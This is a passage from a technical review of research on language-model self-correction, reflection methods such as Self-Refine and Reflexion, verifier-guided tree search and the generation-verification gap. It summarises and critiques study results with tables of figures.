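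Li's explanation, the error-depth hypothesis, is that a weak model often makes arithmetic slips, which it can fix by redoing the calculation, while a strong model's few remaining errors come from misunderstanding the problem or planning the solution badly. In Li's data, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation errors, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. But each model classified its own errors, and a model that has misunderstood a problem may not be able to classify that error correctly. The samples may also have been very small. DeepSeek's shares were 44%, 33% and 22%, which are impossible with 30 errors but match four, three and two errors out of nine.

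Another, simpler explanation is that many of DeepSeek's 30 apparent errors may be on questions with a wrong or ambiguous reference answer, which revision would not fix. Vendrow and colleagues judged about 5% of GSM8K questions faulty, which would be about 25 of Li's 500. The same 25 questions would matter much less among GPT-3.5's 168 errors.

Results from other experiments are mixed. Tao and colleagues told five models which of their answers to four-option math questions were wrong, without giving the right answer. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest, fixed 41.3% of its errors and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 37.2%, while Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B, the two weakest, fixed about 17%. A model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the other three would fix 33.3%, so the weaker models must often have repeated their first answer or favored another wrong one. On the satisfiability problems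 that Stav and colleagues used, Gemini 3 Pro fixed all of its errors and Mistral Large fixed half. On BBEH, however, Gemini 3 Pro fixed the smallest share of the five models. Perhaps a strong model's remaining errors are hard to fix unless the task offers a clear way to check answers.

Even if Li's correction rates are right, they affect the overall gain less than the models' initial accuracy does. DeepSeek fixed five errors, so it would break even if it spoiled five of its 470 right answers, or 1.1%. GPT-3.5 would break even if it spoiled 45 of 332, or 13.6%. If DeepSeek had corrected errors at GPT-3.5's rate, its break-even point would have risen only to about 1.7%. Li didn't have the models revise their right answers, so the experiment doesn't establish which of them would have gained overall.

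### Revising only some of the answers

The same reasoning applies to individual questions. Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, had GPT-3.5 write four independent answers to each question, criticize each one, and give a final answer based on all the answers and criticisms. This reflection made its answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but lowered its accuracy on HotpotQA from 80.3% to 76.2%. HotpotQA accuracy was 80.8% when the model was shown its four answers without the criticisms, so the loss came from the criticisms.

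On HotpotQA, the effect of reflection depended on how many of the four answers were right. For questions people rated medium difficulty, reflection helped when at most one answer was right and hurt when two or all four were right, but not when three were. For hard questions, it hurt only when all four were right.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since reflection can't improve on four right answers or do worse than four wrong ones. To get more cases in between, Li and colleagues added answers to slightly altered versions of the questions, for a total of ten answers per question. With these ten answers, reflection stopped helping once about 20% were right for easy questions, 30% for medium ones and 50% for hard ones. Without criticisms, GPT-3.5 mostly gave the majority answer. Criticisms made it depart from the majority more often, which helps only if the majority is wrong.

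In practice, nobody knows what share of the sampled answers is right. Li and colleagues suggest using agreement among the samples as a rough guide, and reflecting only when they disagree. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to predict from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, whether to revise it. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% on BoolQ without revision and 72.3% when it revised everything, but 86.0% with a gate. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on a causal reasoning test, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the gate eliminated the entire gain. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every gate was tested on questions it had not been trained or tuned on.

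### Why the rates don't transfer

It would be convenient to measure a model's two rates once and then use them everywhere, but they describe a model, a task and a prompt together. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 and Mistral the same 500 arithmetic problems and then had each solve them again with the other's worked solution in the prompt:

| Model solving again | Before | After | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
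|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solution | 83.8% | 67.4% | 40% | 27% |
| Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solution | 34.6% | 85.2% | 80% | 6% |

The second solution comes from outside the model, so this isn't self-correction, but the net gain is calculated the same way. The baselines explain some of the contrast, since a model with Llama's two rates that started at Mistral's 34.6% would have gained about 16 points. The quality of the supplied solutions explains much of the rest, because Mistral's were usually wrong and Llama's were usually right. With Llama's solutions, Mistral ended barely above the 83.8% that Llama scored alone, so its second attempt mostly reflected Llama's competence.

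Changing the prompt alone can have a large effect on a second attempt. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also contained material that Mistral had written about the task, Llama broke 100. Tao and colleagues asked models to agree or disagree with an earlier answer, and a more neutral prompt sharply reduced how often the models revised film ratings. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the length of the reply also determines whether a model that meets pushback gives up a right answer or corrects a wrong one.

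Rates averaged over many tasks can also give wrong predictions when the mix of tasks changes. Reitich's arithmetic problems had five levels of nesting. For Mistral with Llama's solutions, rates measured on two batches predicted the accuracy on a third to within 0.8 points on average when the mix of levels stayed the same. When the third batch contained only one level, the average error was 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. GSM8K has no such labels, so Reitich tried features such as question length and sentence count, but found only weak differences in the rates.

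Finally, the formula gives the accuracy of single answers, but a system may instead return the most common of several answers. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) points out that revision can then spoil more answers than it fixes without lowering final accuracy. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. On the first, all ten answers are right, and revision spoils three of them, which still leaves a right majority. On the second, four answers are right and six agree on the same wrong answer, and revision fixes two of the six. The number of right answers falls from 14 to 13, but the most common answer is now right on both questions instead of one.

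## Reflection as two abilities, writing criticism and acting on it

To fix a wrong answer, a model has to find what is wrong with it and then write something better. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, separate these steps in a formula. Suppose a review flags a share $d$ of the wrong answers, and revision repairs a share $r$ of those. The review also flags a share $f$ of the right answers, and revision breaks a share $b$ of those. If the model revises only flagged answers, the correction and corruption rates from the break-even condition are

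$$c = d\,r, \qquad g = f\,b.$$

If a model notices 30% of its errors and repairs 30% of those, it corrects only 9% of its errors. If both shares rise to 90%, it corrects 81%. As with multi-step reasoning, gradual improvement in the two abilities can therefore look sudden, and a model that is bad at either one gets little from reflection.

### Self-Refine: feedback, then a rewrite

Self-Refine follows the usual steps of intrinsic self-correction: one model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and revises it. The prompt for each revision includes all earlier drafts and feedback. The model repeats the feedback and revision steps until the feedback indicates that no more changes are needed, or until it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

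In *SELF-REFINE*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) allowed at most four rounds of feedback and revision. They put examples in the feedback prompt to show the model how to point to a particular part of the draft and suggest a concrete change. One draft was a program that added the numbers from 1 to $N$ in a loop. The model criticized the loop as slow and suggested the formula $N(N+1)/2$, which it used in the new draft.

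With Self-Refine, GPT-4's score on dialogue responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, as judged by GPT-4, and the share of programs it made faster rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. On GSM8K math problems, GPT-3.5 gained nothing, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gained only 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback found nothing wrong with 94% of its math answers, although about 25% of them were wrong. Even if the other 6% were all wrong answers, it noticed less than a quarter of its errors.

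Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed revisions of programs and math answers. In 33% of them, the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it suggested the wrong fix. Only 6% failed because the model carried out good feedback badly. On these two tasks, the main weakness of these strong models was writing criticism. In dialogue, they also found rewrites that ignored the feedback or introduced new problems.

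### What went wrong with Vicuna-13B

Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model trained on conversations, had trouble with both steps. When asked to turn an enthusiastic restaurant review into a very negative one, it wrote a good first draft that called the food terrible. Its feedback on this draft was empty, which caused an error in the program. On a later attempt, it criticized a positive remark that the draft didn't contain, and its next draft was a recommendation for a Las Vegas hotel.

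Even when Madaan and colleagues supplied the feedback themselves, Vicuna often repeated its draft or made up a conversation instead of revising. They give no figures for this test. They also used the same prompts as for the stronger models, so an unfamiliar format may have caused some of the failures.

In a mixed version, Vicuna wrote the first answer and ChatGPT wrote both the feedback and the revision. Accuracy on math problems rose from 24.18% to 40.5%. This doesn't isolate the value of better feedback, because ChatGPT could solve the problem itself when it rewrote the answer. ChatGPT alone scored 74.8% on these problems, 34 points higher than the combination. Separating the two abilities would require one test in which ChatGPT writes the feedback and Vicuna the revision, and another with the roles swapped.

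Some later methods use one model to write criticism and another to act on it. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) describes a critic whose training reward depends on how much its criticism improves another model's rewrite. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) goes further and judges criticism by whether a specific model uses it and improves, so even accurate criticism is useless if that model can't follow it.

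### Reflexion: a lesson for the next attempt

In Reflexion, the model retries the whole task from scratch instead of editing a draft. After each attempt, an evaluator reports whether the model succeeded. If it failed, the model writes a short lesson about what went wrong, and the program adds the lesson to the prompt for the next attempt. The program usually keeps only the last one to three lessons so that the prompt doesn't get too long.

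*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a simulated house, where the task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The model found both on the first desk, but it took the mug to the second desk and tried to use the lamp there. After this failed, it wrote that the lamp was on the first desk and that it should go there first. On the next attempt, it did so and succeeded.

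For programming tasks, the model writes up to six tests and the evaluator runs them. With Reflexion, GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. But StarChat-beta, a much weaker open model, averaged 26% over eight runs with or without Reflexion. Shinn and colleagues conclude that the ability to specify self-corrections emerges in stronger, larger models.

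StarChat-beta's result can't show which ability was missing, because the model had to write the tests, write the lesson and use it. The closest evidence comes from GPT-4 on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| Runs its own tests | Writes a lesson | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

GPT-4 improved only when it had both a test result and a written lesson. Without tests, it couldn't tell which programs were already correct, and it broke some of them. This is weak evidence, because the differences were eight points each, or only four problems.

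The quality of the tests matters too. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1%. About 16% of the MBPP programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval. If a weaker model writes worse tests, Reflexion will often accept a wrong program or change a correct one.

### Being told what to fix

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared self-review with outside feedback in 34 models. Its 1,000 problems range from law essays to mathematics, and each has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. A response passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets every one. The models answered each problem once and then had four turns to revise. In one condition they revised without feedback, and in the other they were told which criteria they had failed.

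Without feedback, most models' scores changed by between −2.5 points and zero. Closed reasoning models did slightly better, with gains of up to 2.6 points, and the best final score was 31.3%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feedback improved every model, but by very different amounts:

| Model | First answer | Turn 5, no feedback | Turn 3, feedback | Turn 5, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 0.5% | 0.2% | 14.8% | 22.7% |
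| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 21.2% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 59.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6.1% | 5.8% | 54.9% | 64.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 8.4% | 10.7% | 87.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 94.3% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 73.9% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 87.9% | 94.7% |

Using feedback is a different ability from giving good first answers. GPT-5 scored 19 points above Claude Sonnet 3.7 before feedback and 14 points below it afterward. Larger models don't always score higher after feedback either, since Llama-3.1-405B ended below the 70-billion-parameter version. Lee and colleagues write that most open models with at least 70 billion parameters passed 90% with feedback, but DeepSeek-R1 is the only open model that did so in their published scores.

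The all-or-nothing scoring probably makes the small models look worse at using feedback than they are. If every checklist had ten equally hard, independent criteria, Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 1.4% to 30.1% would mean it went from meeting 65% of the criteria to meeting 89%. Claude Opus 4.1 would have gone from 85% to 99.8%. By this rough calculation, Llama fixed about two-thirds of its failures but seldom fixed all of them in one response.

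Feedback in this experiment may also reveal part of the answer. Language models wrote most of the checklists after seeing a reference answer, so a failed criterion can contain the missing content, and some of the improvement may come from copying it.

Lee and colleagues also gave two models the full checklist without saying which criteria they had failed. By the fifth turn, Llama-3.1-70B reached 48.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8%. These gains were about two-thirds as large as when the models were told which criteria they had failed, so both models could find many of their own faults once they knew what to look for. Putting the checklist in the first prompt might have worked just as well, just as a better first prompt made Self-Refine unnecessary in the 2023 test.

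Written criteria can also help small models. *Reflect* (2026) reports that reviewing and revising answers against 12 written principles improved all three sizes of GPT-4.1, and the smallest, GPT-4.1-Nano, benefited most. As on the satisfiability problems, the weakest model may have had the most to fix.

### Small models reviewing their own work

Instruction-following tests put the criteria in the question itself. On IFEval, a program can check most requirements directly, such as a minimum of 400 words. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, had models answer with chain-of-thought prompting, then review their reasoning and answer and decide whether to revise. The review raised the IFEval scores of 11 of 14 models. These are some of the results:

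| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0% | 40.7% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.9% | 31.6% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 16.8% | 13.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.4% | 61.9% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 57.7% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 84.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 92.1% |

Review lowered the scores of the ordinary 1B and 1.5B models by five to six points. Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that these models can't yet criticize and improve their own output well enough. But the distilled 1.5B model gained six points, so size alone doesn't explain the losses.

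The count of 11 improved models also makes the technique look more effective than it was. Chain-of-thought prompting had lowered the IFEval scores of 13 of the 14 models, and much of the improvement only made up for that loss. Only about half of the models scored higher with review than when they answered directly.

On ComplexBench, where instructions are nested and depend on one another, review lowered the scores of 10 of the 14 models. The score of DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest, fell from 71.1% to 65.2%. A model that successfully reviews its answers against simple requirements may still make them worse when the requirements are harder to check.

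Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *EDGE-GRPO*, tested the repair step more directly. They gave 1,560 problems to math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and kept only the wrong answers. They added a phrase such as "Wait!" or "Something is wrong here" to each and had the models continue. This forced reflection fixed fewer than 5% of the wrong answers in most models. The best result was about 11%, from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

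The phrase "Something is wrong here" indicated that there was an error but not where it was. The low correction rates therefore show that knowing an answer is wrong is often not enough to fix it. These were small models working on hard problems, so the rates shouldn't be compared directly with those for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K.

*Critique-GRPO* (2025) reports more success from telling models only whether their answer was right or wrong, which led them to solve some problems they had failed on all four earlier attempts. However, a fifth attempt can also succeed by luck, so a fair comparison would give the models another try without that feedback.

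### How reflection develops during pre-training

Reflection begins during pre-training, before the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), a study by the company Essential AI, traced it through this stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, by testing 40 saved versions of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave each version a faulty chain of thought, followed by "Wait," and let it continue.

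The researchers tested the model on errors they had planted in correct solutions and on errors in its own reasoning. They ran six tests on 40 versions of the model, giving 240 combinations of version and test for each kind of error. The model overcame at least one planted error in 231 combinations, but at least one of its own in only 154. A single success is a low bar, especially for planted errors, since the GSM8K test had more than 9,000 planted errors.

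On GSM8K, accuracy on planted errors had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of training compute. When the errors were the model's own, the correlation was 0.75 for openly acknowledging a mistake but only 0.26 for reaching the right answer. On one test about program inputs, models also began acknowledging their own errors earlier in training than they began fixing them.

This suggests that models learn to notice errors before they learn to repair them, but the experiment can't rule out that they only learned to announce a mistake after "Wait". Every chain of thought contained an error, so that habit would look like better detection. To measure detection, the researchers would also need to know how often the models announced mistakes in correct reasoning. They took the models' own errors only from questions that every version of the same size had failed, which makes repair especially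 difficult.

Fully trained reasoning models show a similar gap between reflective language and useful reflection. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that small models often express doubt, but that this improves their chance of success much less than it does for larger models.

Further training can change how often a model reflects without making it much more accurate. Zhang, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 long worked solutions, some of which contained reflection. The published averages imply that the share of the model's answers containing reflection rose from about 2% to almost half, but overall accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 27.6%. Accuracy among the answers with reflection rose from 10% to 27%, though the averages imply that the original 10% was only about three right answers out of 30.

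### Flagging an error without supplying the answer

Some errors come from missing knowledge, which a model can't recover by rereading its answer. Polat and colleagues studied such errors by testing four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 528 chemistry and materials questions. A program checked the claims it could, such as a compound's molecular formula, against scientific databases. When it found an error, it gave the model the right value and asked for a new answer.

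The models repaired 80% to 97% of the flagged errors, depending on the type of claim. For molecular formulas, the program flagged 82% of the errors and the models repaired 97% of those. If the program raised no false alarms, an initial error rate of 22% should fall to

$$0.22 \times (1 - 0.82 \times 0.97) \approx 4.5\%.$$

The observed rate was 4%. Here the program did the detecting and also supplied the correction, so the model only had to accept it.

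Formation energies, the energy changes when compounds form from their elements, were harder to check, and the program caught only 19% of the errors in them. Polat and colleagues then added a second detector, which flagged an answer if the model gave different values when asked repeatedly. Detection rose to about 95% for values the program could read, but the error rate stayed level or increased.

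The new flags didn't come with the right value, and only 46% of the flagged answers were right after another try. False alarms also contributed to the failure, because the detector flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's right answers, which the model could then change to wrong ones. The experiment shows that catching more errors isn't enough, but because of the false alarms it doesn't measure exactly how much the missing values mattered.

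Self-criticism without the program was even worse for formation energies, where it fixed 35 wrong answers but broke 55 right ones, raising the error rate from 31% to 38%. By contrast, supplying the right values for molecular formulas helped most where the model had made the most errors. Qwen3-235B's error rate fell from 46% to 1%, while GPT-5.5 started at 1% and could barely improve.

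## Tree search and choosing among candidate answers

A program can use a verifier's judgement to trigger a rewrite, to pick the best of several finished answers, or to decide which unfinished answer to extend. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) compares these uses under one scheme, in which a generator proposes answers or steps, a verifier scores them, and a planning method decides what to do with the scores.

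### Three ways to use a verifier

The simplest planning method is re-ranking, also called best-of-N. The generator writes several complete answers, the verifier scores each one, and the program returns the highest-scoring one.

Iterative correction starts with a complete answer and has the generator revise it. The verifier's scores determine which answer to keep and when to stop. In the version Chen, White and colleagues tested, the program stopped after ten rounds, after three rounds without a better score, or as soon as a score passed 0.99. When one model is both generator and verifier, the method is called self-correction.

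Tree search brings in the verifier before an answer is finished. The program keeps a list of partial answers with their scores and repeats this cycle:

1. **Select.** Take the partial answer with the highest score.
2. **Expand.** Ask the generator for possible next steps.
3. **Complete.** Have the generator continue from each new step to a full answer.
4. **Score.** Have the verifier score the full answers. Each new step gets the best score among the answers that grew from it.
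5. **Update.** Put the extended partial answers back on the list with their scores.

The search ends when the list contains a complete answer. The completions in the third step take most of the time. Chen, White and colleagues tried skipping them and having models judge the partial programs directly, as tree of thoughts does, but the models struggled.

### How one wrong score can lose the answer

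Tree search can fail when the verifier misjudges an early step, as can happen in the Game of 24, a common test for tree search. The player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each number once. For 4, 4, 10 and 10, the only solution is (10 × 10 − 4) ÷ 4, so the only useful first step is 10 × 10 = 100. A verifier may give this step a low score because 100 is far from 24. It may score 10 + 10 = 20 higher because adding a 4 gives 24, but that leaves the other 4 unused, and no combination of 20, 4 and 4 makes 24. The search then extends a branch that contains no solution, and returns to 100 only if the scores on that branch drop far enough. If the program keeps only the few best branches at each step, it may already have discarded 100.

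The verifier judges a right answer once in re-ranking, but in a tree search it judges the branch leading to that answer at every step, so the risk of discarding it compounds, as the risk of error does in a chain of thought. If each of three judgements independently keeps the good branch with probability $q$, the branch survives all three 51% of the time at $q = 0.8$, 73% at $q = 0.9$ and 86% at $q = 0.95$. Tree search is worthwhile only if it finds enough extra right answers to make up for the ones it loses this way.

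Chen, White and colleagues examined 61 questions that re-ranking got right and tree search got wrong. In 35 of them, the verifier scored a wrong program above a correct one. When a wrong partial program got a high score, the search hardly explored the alternatives. In the other 26 questions, the search ended before it found a correct program.

Even a perfect verifier doesn't help at the start if none of the first completions is right, because every step then scores zero and the program has no basis for choosing among them. In one test with perfect scores, iterative correction solved 25 questions that tree search didn't. In 12 of them, the search had chosen the wrong branch when the scores were tied.

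### A threshold in verifier accuracy

To find out how good a verifier has to be, Chen, White and colleagues tested different verifiers with the same generator, CodeLlama-13B, an open model for writing code. The model wrote database queries for 400 questions from Spider and 300 from the harder Bird, and Python programs for 500 GSM8K problems.

They first simulated verifiers of different accuracies. The program calculated each score from the known right answer, then inverted it with a fixed probability, such as 20% for a verifier with 80% accuracy. Re-ranking improved steadily as accuracy rose, and iterative correction was mostly indistinguishable from it until the verifier was perfect. Tree search did worse than both at 80% accuracy or below, but improved sharply at 90% and began to lead there. It took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods.

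They then measured how accurate real models were as verifiers. They showed each model a program, asked if it was correct, and used the probability the model gave to "Yes" as the program's score. Accuracy is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect program in which the correct one scored higher, so guessing would give 50%.

| Verifier | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
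| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

The threshold in this experiment is a level of verifier accuracy, and a model's size doesn't determine whether the model reaches it. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a verifier was above 90% on GSM8K but well below that on both database tests, so it could be good enough to guide a search on one task but not on another. CodeLlama-13B was a poor judge of its own programs. On Spider, its single most likely answer was right 62.3% of the time. When it also served as the verifier, re-ranking lowered this to 57.5%, tree search to 55.5% and iterative correction to 51.7%.

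The worst result came from iterative correction on GSM8K, where CodeLlama-13B fell from 39.4% to 10.2%. When asked for a corrected program, it often copied the old one and added explanations in ordinary language. The added text raised the verifier's score because it shared words with the problem, but it stopped the program from running. Rejecting programs that didn't run, and showing the verifier the results of those that did, raised accuracy to 42.2%.

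The same addition raised GPT-3.5's accuracy as a verifier on Spider from 67.0% to 90.0%. Based on the simulation, this should have been about enough for tree search to beat re-ranking, but tree search scored 66.0% and re-ranking 67.0%. This may be because the simulated errors were milder than a real verifier's. If scores are 1 for right and 0 for wrong, inverting 10% of them at random puts a wrong program strictly above a right one in 1% of pairs and leaves the two tied in 18%. A real verifier with 90% accuracy puts the wrong program first in up to 10% of pairs, and it probably makes the same mistake on similar programs. So a real verifier may need more than 90% accuracy for tree search to win.

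Cost kept Chen, White and colleagues from running a search with GPT-4-Turbo, the only model in the table to score above 90% on any test. They could afford to run tree search on only 100 GSM8K problems, so its lead over re-ranking wasn't statistically significant, even with a perfect verifier.

### When the generator is too weak

A good verifier can't choose a step that the generator never proposes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, pointed out that the 90% figure came from a single generator, and they varied both parts. These are their success rates on the Game of 24, with Gemma-2B, Llama-3-8B or Llama-3-70B as the verifier:

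| Generator | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | Search, 2B verifier | Search, 8B verifier | Search, 70B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.28% | 1.57% | 0.18% | 1.29% | 1.85% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.47% | 10.44% | 10.76% | 33.38% | 33.76% |

When each model checked its own steps, search raised the larger model's score almost tenfold but lowered the smaller model's by one percentage point. The smaller model's drop was small because its score was already low. Even with the 70-billion-parameter model as its verifier, the smaller model scored lower than it did with a plain prompt.

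Chen, Wang and colleagues examined the generators' proposals, using the newer Llama-3.1 models and Gemma-2-27B. In the first two steps of the game, fewer than a quarter of the proposals could still lead to 24. The 70-billion-parameter model had its clearest advantage at the end, when the generator had to combine its three calculations into one expression. The smaller models often copied an example from the prompt instead. A few lines of code could combine the calculations, so part of this weakness has little to do with search.

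They conclude that the generator matters more than the verifier, and note that "Tree of Thoughts" also found step generation to be the bottleneck in this game. The table supports this for the two larger verifiers, since replacing the 8-billion-parameter verifier with the 70-billion one added less than half a point to the larger generator's score. But with the 2-billion-parameter verifier, that generator did no better than with chain-of-thought prompting alone. The verifier therefore also seems to need a minimum capability in this game, somewhere between that of Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, beyond which improving it hardly helps.

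This threshold is much lower than the one for database queries, where even GPT-4-Turbo fell short, probably because it is easier to judge whether three small numbers can make 24 than whether a query fits a question. An accurate enough verifier can also make up for a weak generator. When Chen, Wang and colleagues replaced the verifier with a highly accurate simulated one, search beat the simpler prompts on the Game of 24 even with Llama-3.1-8B as the generator.

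Search helped both model sizes on Knights and Knaves, puzzles about which of three characters always tell the truth and which always lie. With Llama-3.1-8B as the verifier, search raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 17.7% with chain-of-thought prompting to 20.5%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 40.4% to 52.0%. Each step has only two possible answers, so even a weak generator often proposes the right one. On this task, the model with the higher baseline gained more, but neither was too weak to benefit.

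### Small models with trained verifiers

A developer can train a model to judge answers instead of prompting one, without changing the generator's weights. A verifier trained to score individual steps is called a process reward model, and its scores can guide tree search. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that tree search with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its process reward model failed to beat re-ranking on 23 mathematical reasoning problems, despite using more compute. The step scores were poor estimates of whether a partial solution would succeed, and they became less reliable as solutions got longer. Re-ranking avoided this problem by scoring only complete solutions.

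Small trained verifiers do better at the easier job of choosing among finished answers. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters picked the right answer more often than a majority vote did, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The two studies used different verifiers and tests, so they aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that a small model can be good enough to choose among finished answers before it is good enough to guide a search.

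More recent measurements also put trained verifiers below the simulated 90% threshold. *UniScale* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for a verifier's scores on 105,840 answers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one (*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, 2026). This is nearly the measure Chen, White and colleagues used. But the answers in *UniScale* came from 210 questions, so its AUROC often compares a right answer to one question with a wrong answer to another, and it may differ from the verifier's accuracy within a single question.

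*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, is more positive about tasks with reliable final checks, such as mathematics with known numerical answers and programs with tests. It reports that search methods routinely gain 10% to 40% over a single answer on these tasks. Re-ranking might achieve part of that gain with less compute, though. When the verifier's scores are only weakly related to correctness, according to the survey, search can exploit the verifier's mistakes and do worse as it gets more compute. In such cases, it recommends re-ranking or a vote among a few answers.

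### The generation-verification gap

All these methods depend on a verifier that can tell good answers from bad ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's own judgements are worth. Let $J(f)$ be the accuracy of generator $f$, and let $J(f_g)$ be the accuracy of its answers after verifier $g$ has filtered or reweighted them. The generation-verification gap is

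$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f_g) - J(f).$$

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gets four right. If it then approves five of the answers, including three of the right ones, accuracy is 60% among the approved answers and 40% among all ten, a gap of 20 points. If it approved answers at random, the gap would be zero on average.

A model with a high baseline has little room to improve, so Song and colleagues also calculate a relative gap. They divide the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible, then average over all questions. In the example, the model gained 20 of a possible 60 points, so the relative gap is 33%.

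They tested base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions. Each model answered every GSM8K question 128 times and judged each answer once. These are the results for the Qwen-2 family when the model gave a brief justification and a score from 1 to 10, and the program kept answers with at least 8:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
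| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

Song and colleagues report that the relative gap grows with training compute, and they conjecture that it is proportional to the logarithm of compute plus a constant. One exception is Qwen-1.5 7B, which had a smaller relative gap than the 4B version with the same scoring method. The absolute gap shows no such trend. In the table, the largest model gained fewer points than the 1.5-billion-parameter one because it had fewer wrong answers to filter out.

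They also write that small models can't improve themselves this way. They say Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had a gap of zero or less with nearly every verification method, although the models answered 11% to 26% of the questions correctly. Their published figures clearly support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. Most of the other two models' gaps were slightly positive, and Qwen-2 0.5B gained up to 4.6 points when it labeled each answer "Correct" or "Incorrect". So on GSM8K, the threshold for a positive gap seems to be at or below half a billion parameters for the Qwen-2 family.

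The verification method matters for larger models too. With one version of the "Correct" or "Incorrect" method, filtering lowered Qwen-1.5 14B's accuracy by 5.6 points. When the model justified its score first, filtering raised accuracy by 1.7 points.

In another experiment, Song and colleagues had models judge each other's answers. The gap grew when a stronger verifier judged the same generator, and shrank when the same verifier judged a stronger generator, because a strong generator's errors are harder to detect. Using a small model to check a large one's answers saves money but doesn't always improve them.

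#### Tasks where checking should be easy

Sudoku should favor self-checking, since a filled-in grid is much easier to check than to complete. But on 288 small puzzles with four rows and four columns, only a few of the largest models benefited:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.8% | +17.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.6% | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.7% | +5.5 |

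Qwen-2 72B's own checks almost tripled its accuracy, while Qwen-2 7B's were useless. The two Llama models have the same number of parameters and nearly the same baseline, yet only the newer one could usefully check its answers. Song and colleagues suggest most models saw many checked mathematics solutions in training but few checked sudoku grids, so checking sudoku takes general reasoning that small models lack. The difference between the Llama models is consistent with an effect of training but doesn't show which part of the training mattered.

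On trivia questions, by contrast, all the gaps were close to zero or negative, even for Qwen-2 72B, which answered 41% correctly. As with the chemistry questions, rereading an answer doesn't supply a missing fact, so a more capable verifier helps only if it has more factual knowledge or can look facts up.

### Resampling until a test passes

A test can also act as a verifier by accepting or rejecting each answer, so a model can keep trying until an answer passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a weak, cheap model can't match a strong one just by trying more often if some wrong answers pass the test.

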